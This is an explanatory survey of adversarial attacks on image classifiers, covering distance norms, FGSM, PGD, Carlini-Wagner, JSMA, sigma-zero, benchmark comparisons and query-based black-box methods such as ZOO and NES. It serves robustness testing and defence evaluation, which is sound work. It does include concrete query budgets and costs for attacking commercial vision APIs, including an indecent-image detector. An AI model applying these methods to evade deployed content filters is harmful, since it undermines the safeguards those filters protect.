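# Black-box adversarial attacks on image classifiers: feature-weighted perturbations and gradient-based methods compared

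## What is a black-box attack on an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns the class it probably belongs to, such as stop sign, tabby cat or the digit 7. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered so slightly that a person still sees the same thing, but the classifier puts it in another class. An attack is a procedure for finding such a picture. Gradient-based attacks compute the alteration from the network's internals. A black-box attacker cannot see these internals and has to work from the classifier's outputs for the images they submit, or from another network that resembles the target.

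According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues independently discovered in 2013 that gradient optimisation produces adversarial images. Szegedy's group also coined the term "adversarial example". Both groups' methods needed full access to the model. Black-box attacks, which don't need such access, came later. Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017) proposed one in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*. It picks the pixels to change from visually salient spots in the image and treats the search for the smallest change as a two-player game.

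### What goes in and what comes out

The network receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image has three numbers for every position, one each for red, green and blue. Wicker and colleagues call each position a pixel and each colour channel at a position a dimension, so a 32 by 32 colour image has 1,024 pixels and 3,072 dimensions. Each number usually ranges from 0 (channel off) to 1 (channel at full).

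The network uses these numbers to compute one raw score per class, called a logit. Finally, the softmax function converts the logits into values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, which Carlini and Wagner (2016) treat as probabilities in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The classifier predicts the class with the highest value, and that value is its confidence in the prediction.

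The margin is the gap between a classifier's scores for the top class and the runner-up. If a photograph of a cat scores 0.70 for cat, 0.20 for dog and 0.10 for fox, the margin is 0.50. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes this gap as the quantity that attackers with access to the scores commonly try to reduce. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) counts an attack as successful when the margin is below zero, which makes sense if the margin is always the original class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. If the altered photograph scores 0.40 for cat and 0.45 for dog, the margin is −0.05 and the attack has succeeded. An attacker who sees only the predicted class learns the sign of the margin but not its size.

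### The definition

Write x for the original image, N(x) for its predicted class and ‖x′ − x‖ for the distance between two images. In the definition of Wicker and colleagues, x′ is an adversarial example for x within distance d when

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ d and N(x′) ≠ N(x).

The classifier must also have classified the original image correctly. Otherwise, as Carlini and Wagner note, an attack on a classifier that is right 80% of the time would require a change of size zero on the other 20% of images. Some papers compare the new answer with the true class instead of N(x). Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, point out that the two definitions agree if the attacker starts from correctly classified images and the alteration doesn't change the true class.

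The formula uses the bound d in place of a human judgment that the image still shows the same thing. This works only as well as the distance measure matches human perception. With a large enough d, a photograph of a dog would count as an adversarial example for a photograph of a cat.

### Four distances

Let δ = x′ − x be the perturbation, with one entry per dimension. Papers on adversarial examples measure its size in four main ways.

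- L0 is the number of entries that are not zero.
- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes.
- L2 is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L∞ is the largest single change.

The L1, L2 and L∞ norms of a perturbation δ all come from the formula ‖δ‖_p = (Σ|δ_i|^p)^(1/p), with p = 1, p = 2 and p growing without limit. L0 is written the same way, but it is the number of nonzero entries in δ.

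Take a patch of four colour pixels in which an attacker changes two.

| | Before (R, G, B) | After (R, G, B) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel A | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 | +0.4, 0, 0 |
| Pixel B | 0.6, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | −0.2, +0.2, +0.1 |
| Pixels C and D | unchanged | unchanged | 0 |

L1 is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9. L2 is √(0.16 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01) = √0.25 = 0.5. L∞ is 0.4, the change in the red channel of pixel A. L0 is 4 if it counts the dimensions that differ (one in A and three in B), or 2 if it counts pixels.

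L0 distance can be a count of changed pixels or of changed dimensions, and both are in use. Carlini and Wagner count two pixels as different if any of the three colours differ, because they see no point in a measure that lets an attacker change one colour plane but not another. They drop this rule when they compare their attack with others that count dimensions. On colour images the dimension count can be anything from one to three times the pixel count, so L0 figures from different papers can be off by a factor of three because of the counting method alone. On greyscale images the two counts agree. The distinction is still not always kept. *GRAPE* (2026), a paper on Bayesian optimisation with an attack among its test problems, gives d = 32 × 32 = 1,024 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, which is the number of pixels.

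Whether a perturbation counts as small also depends on which of the four distances is used. Suppose every one of the 150,528 dimensions of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph shifts by 0.01. The L∞ distance is 0.01, forty times smaller than that of the patch above, but the L2 distance is about 3.9, nearly eight times larger than the patch's. An attack built for L∞ will therefore change every pixel a little, while one built for L0 will change a few pixels a lot. Carlini and Wagner do not rank the measures and say that none matches human perception perfectly. Wicker and colleagues likewise use them because they are the measures available.

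### Two problems under one name

Given a distance, an attacker can set out to solve either of two problems.

*Smallest change:* find the δ with the least ‖δ‖ for which N(x + δ) ≠ N(x).

*Fixed distance:* given a limit ε, find any δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε for which N(x + δ) ≠ N(x).

When the size of the perturbation is limited, the attack typically lowers some loss, such as the margin, while staying inside the limit. *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of gradient-based attacks, rates finding the smallest perturbation as the harder problem, since the attack must both find an adversarial example and shrink it. Feature-guided search is an attack of this harder kind.

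Solving the first problem would also solve the second for every ε, because an attack limited to ε can succeed exactly when the smallest successful change is no larger than ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use this to argue against testing at a single distance. Robust accuracy is the share of images that stay correctly classified under every perturbation up to ε. It falls as ε grows, and the curves of two models can cross, so the more robust model at one ε can be the less robust at another. When they moved ε away from the value used by a standard public ranking, 17 defences on CIFAR-10 moved at least five places in the ranking under L2.

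Practical attacks seldom guarantee that they have found the smallest change, so the distance an attack returns is an upper bound. An adversarial example at L2 distance 0.5 proves that the nearest one lies no further than 0.5, but there may be another at 0.3. Similarly, when the distance is fixed, a successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists within it, but a failed attack does not rule one out. High robust accuracy may therefore mean a strong model or a weak attack, and Scionis and colleagues stress that the accuracy alone is not enough to determine which. Showing that no adversarial example exists within some distance takes a mathematical proof, which Carlini and Wagner describe as substantially more difficult to put into practice.

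### Any wrong class, or a chosen one

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong class. A targeted attack has to make it give a specific wrong class that the attacker chose beforehand. If the attacker wants a stop sign to be classified as a speed limit sign, for example, any other result counts as a failure.

The difficulty of a targeted attack depends on the target class, so Carlini and Wagner report separate results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target. The easiest-target result is close to an untargeted one, since an untargeted attack can try every wrong class and keep the successful image nearest the original. A report that lists query counts or distances for targeted and untargeted attacks together should warn readers that the two are not directly comparable.

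### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's parameters and can compute gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a tiny change in each input dimension. NIST's definition also includes knowledge of the training data. NIST calls an attack grey-box when the attacker has only partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters.

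Black-box settings differ in what the interface returns to the attacker. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes three such settings and tests attacks in each on Inception v3, a classifier trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet. The attacks were targeted at a randomly chosen class, with an L∞ limit of 0.05, or about 13 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image channel.

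| What comes back | Commercial example at the time | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | Clarifai's detector of indecent images | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Score of the top class only | Google Cloud Vision (top few classes) | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | Google Photos | 90% | 2.7 million |

These methods date from 2018, and the last row is based on 100 images, while the others are based on 1,000. Still, hiding the scores multiplied the median number of queries by more than 200. Attacks that use scores are called score-based, and those that see only the predicted class are called label-only or decision-based. Javeri and colleagues still describe score-based attacks as typically needing fewer queries and succeeding more often.

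An attack that uses more information from the classifier is not always better. Suya and colleagues found only one attack designed for interfaces that return the top few scores, although they consider this the most likely arrangement in deployed systems. They built a stronger one, but it still did worse than an existing label-only attack, which can run on the same interface by ignoring the scores. The gap reflects the greater effort researchers have put into label-only attacks.

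An attacker may also use a surrogate model, another network that is open to inspection. In a transfer attack, the attacker uses the surrogate's gradients to compute an adversarial example and then submits it to the target, which it often fools as well. According to Suya and colleagues, success depends on how closely the two models' decision boundaries agree and on whether the perturbation exploits something they share rather than a quirk of the surrogate. A pure transfer attack needs no feedback from the target, so it is the only option when the attacker gets a single attempt. Targeted examples transfer less reliably, which Ilyas and colleagues give as a reason for using queries instead. Hybrid attacks combine the two methods. They start from a perturbation computed on the surrogate and correct it using the target's outputs, or use those outputs to improve the surrogate.

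### Queries, budgets and success rates

A query is one image submitted to the classifier together with the answer received. The query budget is the largest number of queries allowed per image before the attack counts as failed. Price, rate limits and the wish to avoid suspicion all restrict how many queries an attacker can make. Ilyas and colleagues calculated that a million-query attack on one image would cost about $2,400 at Clarifai's prices, which were $2.40 per thousand queries beyond a free allowance. But an attacker who owns a device with the model sealed inside can query it without limit.

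*Contract And Conquer* (2026) defines the success rate as the fraction of images for which the method finds an adversarial example within the query budget. This rate means little without the distance measure, the limit on that distance and the query budget, since raising the limit or the budget can only help the attacker. An average query count can also mislead if it covers only successes, because an attack that succeeds on the easy images and gives up on the rest will appear to need few queries.

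Scionis and colleagues use "query" in a second sense, to mean any forward or backward pass through the network. A black-box attacker cannot make a backward pass, which computes gradients, so the paper's budget of 4,000 queries is not the same as 4,000 images sent to a closed service.

### Why test without gradients

The most obvious reason to use a black-box attack is that many deployed models are closed. An outside tester can send images to a commercial service but cannot download its parameters, and NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind because they use interfaces open for normal use. Wicker and colleagues add that a network's parameters may change as it continues to learn. A test that doesn't rely on those parameters can be reused unchanged on the next version.

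It is less clear how much real attackers use these methods. In one case that NIST recounts, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images rather than using optimisation.

Black-box attacks are also useful to testers who have the model's parameters. A defence can make the gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples, for instance by adding a step to the network whose slope is zero almost everywhere. A gradient-based attack then fails, and the model looks robust. NIST describes several defences of this type that attackers broke by approximating the missing gradient. A search that only compares the model's outputs does not need the slope, so if it finds adversarial examples close to the original where the gradient-based attack found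 none, the apparent robustness was an artefact of the test. Suya and colleagues point out that gradient-free attacks also work on models that never had a usable gradient.

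## How do gradient-based attacks find a perturbation?

Training a neural network uses a loss function, which is small when the network scores the correct class highly and large when it doesn't. Backpropagation works backwards through the layers to compute how quickly the loss changes with each parameter. These slopes form the gradient, and training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker can use the same procedure but hold the parameters fixed and compute a slope for each color channel of each pixel. If the slope for a pixel's red channel is positive, adding a little red there raises the loss and makes the network favor the correct class less.

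The loss is J(θ, x, y), where θ is the network's parameters, x is the image and y is its correct class. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓJ, has 3,072 entries for a CIFAR-10 image. One forward pass through the network gives the loss, and one backward pass then gives all 3,072 entries.

The slopes are accurate only close to the current image. They also don't determine how far each dimension should move, which depends on the distance the attacker wants to keep small.

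### One classifier, three distances

Suppose a classifier has two classes and its margin, in logits, is 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃. For the three-dimensional image x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.4), the margin is 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The weights (2, −1, 0.5) are the gradient of the margin, and they are the same for every image because the model is linear. To reach the boundary between the classes, the attacker needs a perturbation δ with 2δ₁ − δ₂ + 0.5δ₃ = −0.7. Lowering the margin slightly further flips the label.

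The L∞ norm measures only the largest change to any entry, so the smallest L∞ perturbation that reaches the boundary moves every entry by the same amount ε, each against the sign of its weight. This lowers the margin by ε(2 + 1 + 0.5) = 3.5ε, and the margin reaches zero at ε = 0.2.

The smallest L2 change is spread over the entries in proportion to their weights, because squaring makes one large change count for more than several small ones with the same total. Its length is 0.7 / √(4 + 1 + 0.25), or about 0.31.

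The smallest L0 change alters only the first entry, and lowering it by 0.35 is enough. Neither of the other entries could do this alone, since the second would have to rise to 1.2 and the third fall to −1.0, both outside the valid range.

| Distance minimised | Perturbation | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (−0.20, +0.20, −0.20) | 3 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| L2 | (−0.27, +0.13, −0.07) | 3 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
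| L0 | (−0.35, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

All three perturbations come from the same gradient, but none is best under all three distances. In a deep network, the gradient is no longer constant, so the attacker has to estimate it again as the image changes.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned the L∞ calculation into an attack on deep networks, the fast gradient sign method:

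x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every dimension with a nonzero slope moves up or down by ε. This is the best possible attack on a two-class linear model within that L∞ limit, but it only approximates the best attack on a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues expected it to work on deep networks anyway, because designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train.

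The same argument explains why imperceptible changes can be enough. If an image has n dimensions and the weights have average size m, the perturbation shifts the output of a linear model by εmn, while the L∞ distance stays at ε however large n is. For a photograph with 150,528 dimensions, the output would shift by about 15 if m and ε were both 0.01. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel.

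In the 2014 experiments, an ε of 0.25 raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9% on MNIST, a standard set of greyscale handwritten digits. A maxout network, a type of neural network, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. An ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the way from black to white. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by arguing that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits.

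The method is much weaker when the attacker wants a particular wrong class. The attacker then computes the loss for the target class and takes a step that lowers it. Carlini and Wagner tried this with randomly chosen targets and searched for the smallest ε that worked on each image. They succeeded on 42% of MNIST images, 51% of CIFAR-10 images and 2% of ImageNet images. With several small steps instead of one large step, the success rates were 100%, 100% and 99%. The gradient at the original image was evidently a poor predictor of how the loss changes farther from that image.

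### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues proposed, is the standard way to take those small steps. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives the update as

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)))

where α is the step size and Π is a projection, which moves a point that has left the permitted region back to the nearest point inside it. Under an L∞ limit, an attack proceeds as follows.

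1. Start from a random image within ε of the original.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image.
3. Move every dimension by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip each dimension so that it stays within ε of its original value and within the valid range. *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019) applies both limits in one projection.
5. Repeat for a set number of steps. In the version in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024), the attacker keeps whichever perturbation gave the highest loss along the way.

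Suppose one dimension starts at 0.50, with ε = 0.10 and α = 0.04. If its slope stays positive, it moves to 0.54, then 0.58, then 0.62, which the projection cuts back to 0.60. If the slope has changed sign by then, the next step takes it down to 0.56. The fast gradient sign method cannot make that correction because it takes only one step. On the three-entry linear model, the slopes never change sign, so four steps of 0.05 from the original image would end exactly where one step of 0.2 does.

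Madry and colleagues ran PGD from many random starting points and found that the runs ended at similar local maxima of the loss. According to *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023), they concluded from this that PGD is the strongest attack possible with first-order information, meaning slopes alone. This experimental evidence doesn't prove the claim, since there could be a higher maximum that none of the runs reached. Later results also count against taking the claim literally. In the L∞ ranking for CIFAR-10 in *AttackBench*, plain PGD came fourth, and the top two places went to versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), a variant that adjusts its step size as it runs.

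PGD needs a value of ε in advance, so it solves the fixed-distance problem. *AttackBench* runs it repeatedly with different values of ε to search for the smallest change. The search doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one value that fails and one that succeeds, then bisects the interval between them. All these runs must share one budget.

### The Carlini–Wagner L2 attack

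Carlini and Wagner went after the smallest change directly. Their difficulty was that the predicted class stays constant over a whole region and then jumps, so it has no useful slope. They replaced the condition "the network predicts target class t" with a function that falls smoothly as the image approaches the target:

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Here Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit for class i. With κ = 0, f is positive while some other class leads and zero once the target has caught up. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the target leads by κ, which produces a more confident misclassification. The attack then minimises a sum of two terms:

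‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

The first term keeps the image close to the original, and the second moves it towards the target class. The constant c sets the balance between them. In the linear example, the gradients of the two terms cancel at δ = −(c/2)·(2, −1, 0.5) as long as the margin is positive. With c = 0.2, the margin stops at 0.175 and the attack fails. At c ≈ 0.267, the margin reaches zero and δ is the L2 perturbation in the table. Raising c further makes no difference in this example, because f is flat beyond the boundary. In a deep network, if c is too large, the first steps reduce f quickly without limiting the distance, and the search ends at a larger perturbation than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to look for the smallest c that works.

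The attack keeps the image valid through a change of variable, replacing each entry of the new image with ½(tanh(v) + 1) and optimising v. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, each entry stays between 0 and 1 without clipping during the optimisation.

Carlini and Wagner tested seven candidates for f, and the choice mattered a great deal. On MNIST with random targets, the attack succeeded on 44% of images when f used the gap between softmax probabilities and on 100% when it used the gap between logits. A softmax probability is almost flat around the original image and steep near the boundary, so no single c works well in both regions.

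Each channel of a real image has only 256 levels, but the attack treats the values as continuous and rounds them at the end. Rounding can undo a very small perturbation. When this happened, Carlini and Wagner changed one value at a time until the image was adversarial again, and this repair never failed.

This takes far more computation than PGD. In the tests of the seven functions, each attack ran 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 optimisation steps per round, or 200,000 in all, although 1,000 steps per round usually came close to the final result. But the perturbations were small. For untargeted attacks on ImageNet, the mean L2 distance was 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool, an earlier attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest boundary.

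The L∞ version needed a different penalty because the slope of the L∞ distance is zero for every entry except the largest. If two entries are nearly tied, the optimiser shrinks one while the other grows, then does the reverse, and makes no progress. Carlini and Wagner penalised every entry above a threshold and lowered the threshold by a tenth after each success.

### Why it is hard to change only a few pixels

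L0 is even worse for a gradient method. The count of changed entries stays the same when an entry of δ moves from 0.30 to 0.29, so the slope is zero, and the count drops by one in a single jump when an entry moves from 0.01 to exactly 0. The attacker therefore can't use the slope to find which entries are unnecessary. Trying every combination is also infeasible, because there are roughly 10⁶⁰ ways to choose 24 of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

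Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, avoided the problem by using the gradient only to rank pixels. Their Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) starts from the Jacobian, a table of slopes with one entry for every combination of output class and input dimension. For each dimension i they compute two numbers:

- aᵢ, the slope of the target class's output
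- bᵢ, the sum of the slopes of all the other classes' outputs

If aᵢ is negative or bᵢ is positive, the dimension's score is zero. Otherwise, its score is aᵢ · |bᵢ|, which is high when increasing that dimension raises the target class's output and lowers the output of the other classes.

Very few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack scores pairs. In an example from the paper, one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, and another has a = −0.5 and b = −6. Neither pixel meets both conditions alone, but their sums, a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, do. The attack raises the best pair to full intensity, removes both pixels from the candidates and recomputes the Jacobian. It repeats these steps until the network predicts the target class, it reaches the limit on changed pixels or no candidates remain.

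On MNIST, Papernot and colleagues reached the chosen class in 97.10% of attempts and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. But the method is greedy. It picks each pair of pixels using slopes that hold only for tiny changes, then changes those pixels as much as possible, and it never undoes a change.

JSMA also scales badly. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) describes the computation needed for a full Jacobian as largely overlooked. An ordinary backward pass gives the slopes of one output, so computing the Jacobian this way takes ten passes for ten digits and a thousand for the classes of ImageNet. Carlini and Wagner estimated that the search over pairs takes another 2³⁶ operations (about 69 billion) per step on the ImageNet images they used, and they recorded JSMA as failing on every image.

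Their own L0 attack works in the opposite direction. JSMA begins with no pixels and adds them, while the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack begins with all of them and removes the least useful one at a time:

1. Run the L2 attack, changing only the pixels still allowed.
2. For each pixel, multiply its change by the slope of f at the adversarial image. The size of the product estimates how much that pixel contributed.
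3. Fix the pixel with the smallest contribution at its original value for good.
4. Repeat until the L2 attack fails, and return the last success.

In the linear example, the L2 perturbation lowers the margin by 0.53 through the first entry, 0.13 through the second and 0.03 through the third. The third entry contributes least, so the attack fixes it at its original value and runs again, which gives (−0.28, +0.14, 0). The second entry now contributes least, so the attack fixes it too and reaches the one-entry solution, (−0.35, 0, 0).

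When Carlini and Wagner removed the pixel with the smallest change, without multiplying by the slope, the final count of changed pixels was 1.5 times higher. Each round starts from the previous solution, which saves a good deal of time. With random targets, the attack changed an average of 16 entries on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10, compared with 45 and 58 for the better of two JSMA versions. Once the attack fixes a pixel, it never frees it again, so the final set may not be the smallest possible.

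### σ-zero: a smooth version of the count

A more recent remedy gives the count a slope. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace L0 with the sum over all dimensions of

δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

An entry of 0.35 contributes 0.99 to this sum, an entry of 0.01 contributes 0.09, and an entry of 0 contributes nothing. The sum is therefore close to the true count when the changes are large, and it falls smoothly as an entry shrinks.

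The attack minimises this sum, divided by the number of dimensions, plus a loss based on the logit gap. While the network still predicts the correct class, the loss pushes the image towards the boundary. Once the image has crossed, the loss is zero and only the sum is left to minimise, so the steps shrink the perturbation. If the image falls back into its original class, the loss pushes it towards the boundary again.

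The smooth count leaves many entries tiny but not zero, so after every step the attack sets any change below a threshold to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises while the image is adversarial and falls while it isn't. The attack also divides the gradient by its largest entry, which makes the step length independent of the gradient's size. It reduces the step size over time.

Cinà and colleagues removed these parts one by one. On one CIFAR-10 model, the full attack changed a median of 32 of the 3,072 dimensions. The median rose to 3,070 without the threshold and to 65 without the scaling of the gradient. Keeping the threshold constant made almost no difference, with the median still at 32, so the paper's claim that every component is essential is too strong for adjusting the threshold.

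In their main tests, Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with 11 other attacks on 18 models: two for MNIST, ten for CIFAR-10 and six for ImageNet. Most of the models had been trained to resist attacks. The tests used the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets and 1,000 ImageNet images. The attacks were untargeted and ran for up to 1,000 steps. The table compares σ-zero with two of the other attacks. The Brendel–Bethge attack starts from an image already in a wrong class and follows the boundary towards the original. Fast Minimum Norm (FMN) was the best of the faster attacks. Each cell gives the median number of changed dimensions, counting each colour channel separately, and the mean time per image.

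| Model | σ-zero | Brendel–Bethge | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ attacks | 11 (0.7 s) | 16 (4.7 s) | 26 (0.6 s) |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L1 attacks | 32 (0.4 s) | 34 (5.3 s) | 52 (0.2 s) |
| ImageNet, no defence | 5 (1.2 s) | 7 (232 s) | 12 (0.7 s) |
| ImageNet, trained against L∞ attacks | 23 (5.7 s) | 31 (178 s) | 58 (4.3 s) |

σ-zero found the smallest perturbations in every row, but its lead over Brendel–Bethge is slim on the second model. The clearer gain there is in speed. Against FMN the times are similar and the perturbations are about 40% to 60% smaller.

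### What a step costs, and why the code matters

For most of these attacks, each step takes one forward and one backward pass. The fast gradient sign method therefore needs one of each, PGD with 100 steps needs 100, and σ-zero with 1,000 steps needs 1,000. Some implementations do more work per step, so step counts alone can be misleading. *AttackBench* notes that certain implementations of the Carlini–Wagner attack compute the gradients of two logits separately, which takes two backward passes when one would be enough.

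The benchmark covers 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six public libraries and from the original researchers' code. Each implementation was allowed up to 2,000 forward and backward passes combined per image. The benchmark scores attacks against the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image. An attack scores 100 if it matches that size on every image and 0 if it never succeeds within the range of distances considered.

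Some differences between attacks are what the theory would predict. On CIFAR-10 under L∞, the fast gradient sign method scored 62.9 and its iterative version 94.6. Nearly all the highest-ranked attacks rescale the gradient so that its size doesn't determine the step length, and none of the first-place attacks uses a fixed step size. The Carlini–Wagner L∞ attack scored only 62.5, but the budget allowed it a small fraction of the steps its designers used.

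Differences between implementations of the same attack were sometimes just as large. APGD under L1 scored 90.9 on CIFAR-10 with the original code and 26 with the ART library. By default, the ART version restarted from five random points instead of one and used up its passes before it could try smaller distances. On ImageNet under L2, the original APGD code scored 36.2, while another library's version, which used a different loss function, scored 95.9. The benchmark also revealed bugs, including one that made a library's DeepFool crash on certain labels.

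A gradient-based attack may therefore perform poorly more because of a default setting than because of the method itself. This may also be true when a paper uses such an attack as a baseline for a new one.

σ-zero came first under L0, with 98.4 on CIFAR-10 and 99.8 on ImageNet. This is less independent than it looks, since three of its designers also worked on the benchmark. The score also measures closeness to the best of only six L0 implementations, and JSMA was not among them. No attack scored 100 under any distance. A tester who wants the smallest perturbation for each image should run several attacks and keep the best result, which is the reasoning behind ensembles such as AutoAttack.

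## How do query answers replace the gradient?

A backward pass gives the slope for every dimension of an image at once. An attacker who can only submit images and read scores has to measure the slopes, and the textbook way is a finite difference. The attacker raises one dimension by a small amount h, lowers it by h, and divides the difference in the loss f by 2h:

slope of dimension i ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

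Here eᵢ is a vector with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else, so only dimension i changes. The three-dimensional linear classifier from the previous section had a margin of 0.7 and weights (2, −1, 0.5). With h = 0.01, raising the first dimension by h gives a margin of 0.72, and lowering it by h gives 0.68. The estimate is 0.04 / 0.02 = 2, which is the correct weight.

This version, called a central difference, measures on both sides of the original value, so it takes two queries per dimension. One gradient requires 6,144 queries for a 32 by 32 colour image and 301,056 for a 224 by 224 one. At the larger size, PGD with 100 steps would need about 30 million queries per image, or roughly $72,000 at the Clarifai prices that Ilyas and colleagues used. Measuring on one side only, with the unaltered image as a shared baseline, halves the number of queries but is less accurate.

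An attacker needs only a rough estimate of the gradient. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) took single fast-gradient-sign steps on 1,000 ImageNet images with an L∞ limit of 0.05. They set a random 20% of the gradient signs correctly and the rest by coin flip, so about 60% were right overall. The classifier still misclassified more than 60% of the images. Every method below saves queries by using a similarly rough estimate or none at all.

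### Measuring a few dimensions at a time

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) used central differences to run the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack on a closed model. The name stands for zeroth-order optimisation, or optimisation from function values alone.

Carlini and Wagner's loss uses logits, but a closed model usually returns probabilities, so Chen and colleagues take the logarithm of each probability. The logarithm of a softmax probability is the class's logit minus a term that is the same for all classes. That term cancels when one class's log probability is subtracted from another's, so an attacker who sees all the probabilities can recover the difference between the two logits, up to rounding. Chen and colleagues call the logarithm essential because a well-trained network often gives nearly all the probability to one class.

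ZOO doesn't wait for a full gradient before it moves. It picks 128 dimensions at random, measures their slopes with 256 queries, changes those dimensions and picks again. Adam, a standard optimiser, sets the step for each dimension from the slopes measured there earlier. One extra query, for the current image, also gives the curvature in every measured dimension:

curvature of dimension i ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − 2f(x) + f(x − h·eᵢ)] / h²

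Chen and colleagues tried using the curvature to choose the step length (Newton's method), but Adam usually ran faster and found smaller perturbations.

A photograph has too many dimensions for ZOO to search directly. On Inception v3, which takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, ZOO searches for a 32 by 32 perturbation and enlarges it to fit. That cuts the search from 268,203 dimensions to 3,072. Such coarse perturbations may not include an adversarial example, so for difficult cases the attack moves up to 64 by 64 and then 128 by 128. At the higher resolutions, it also samples more often from the regions it has changed most so far.

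Chen and colleagues tested these additions on one hard-to-attack photograph of a bagel, trying to make the network classify it as a grand piano. The full attack first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries (256 per iteration). Sampling all regions equally delayed success to iteration 17,403. Without the gradual increase in resolution, the attack did not succeed within 20,000 iterations. A test on one image is not enough to establish how much each addition helps in general.

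On CIFAR-10, ZOO's untargeted attack succeeded on every image tested, with a mean L2 distance of 0.20, compared with 0.18 for the white-box attack it is based on. On ImageNet, it succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images, with a mean distance of 1.20, compared with 0.37 for the white-box attack. Chen and colleagues report running time and iterations rather than query counts, but their limit of 1,500 iterations on ImageNet works out to about 384,000 queries per image.

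### Measuring along random directions

Ilyas and colleagues change every dimension at once. Their method, natural evolution strategies (NES), draws a random vector u with one normally distributed entry per dimension and submits two images, x + σu and x − σu. The difference between the scores gives the slope in the direction u. The attacker repeats this for m directions and averages them, each multiplied by its slope:

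ĝ = (1 / 2mσ) · Σ [P(t | x + σuᵢ) − P(t | x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

P(t | x) is the classifier's confidence in the target class t. When σ is small, the estimate equals the gradient on average over many random directions, because the accidental contributions of individual directions cancel out.

In the linear example, suppose the first direction is (1, 0, −1). The margin's slope along it is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so it contributes (1.5, 0, −1.5). A second direction, (1, −1, 1), has slope 3.5 and contributes (3.5, −3.5, 3.5). The average is (2.5, −1.75, 1.0), and the true gradient is (2, −1, 0.5). All three signs match, though the sizes don't, and the estimate took four queries instead of six. Two other directions might have given a wrong sign.

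Estimating the gradient this way saves few queries with three dimensions but many with 268,203, where central differences would need 536,406 queries before the first PGD step. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries for each gradient estimate and passed its sign to PGD. Their targeted attack used a median of 11,550 queries, which corresponds to 231 steps.

### Reusing earlier and neighbouring slopes

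NES estimates the gradient from scratch at each step. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues show that least squares is the best estimator for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance, and argue that NES gives almost the same estimate.

The formal support for the second claim is weak at realistic sizes. Let an estimate's quality be its inner product with the true gradient g. For 100 queries on an ImageNet-sized image, the proof shows only that least squares' lead over NES is at most 1.25‖g‖². This bound is uninformative because the lead can never exceed ‖g‖² anyway. The practical conclusion, that an attacker who wants to do much better should use outside knowledge, doesn't depend on this bound.

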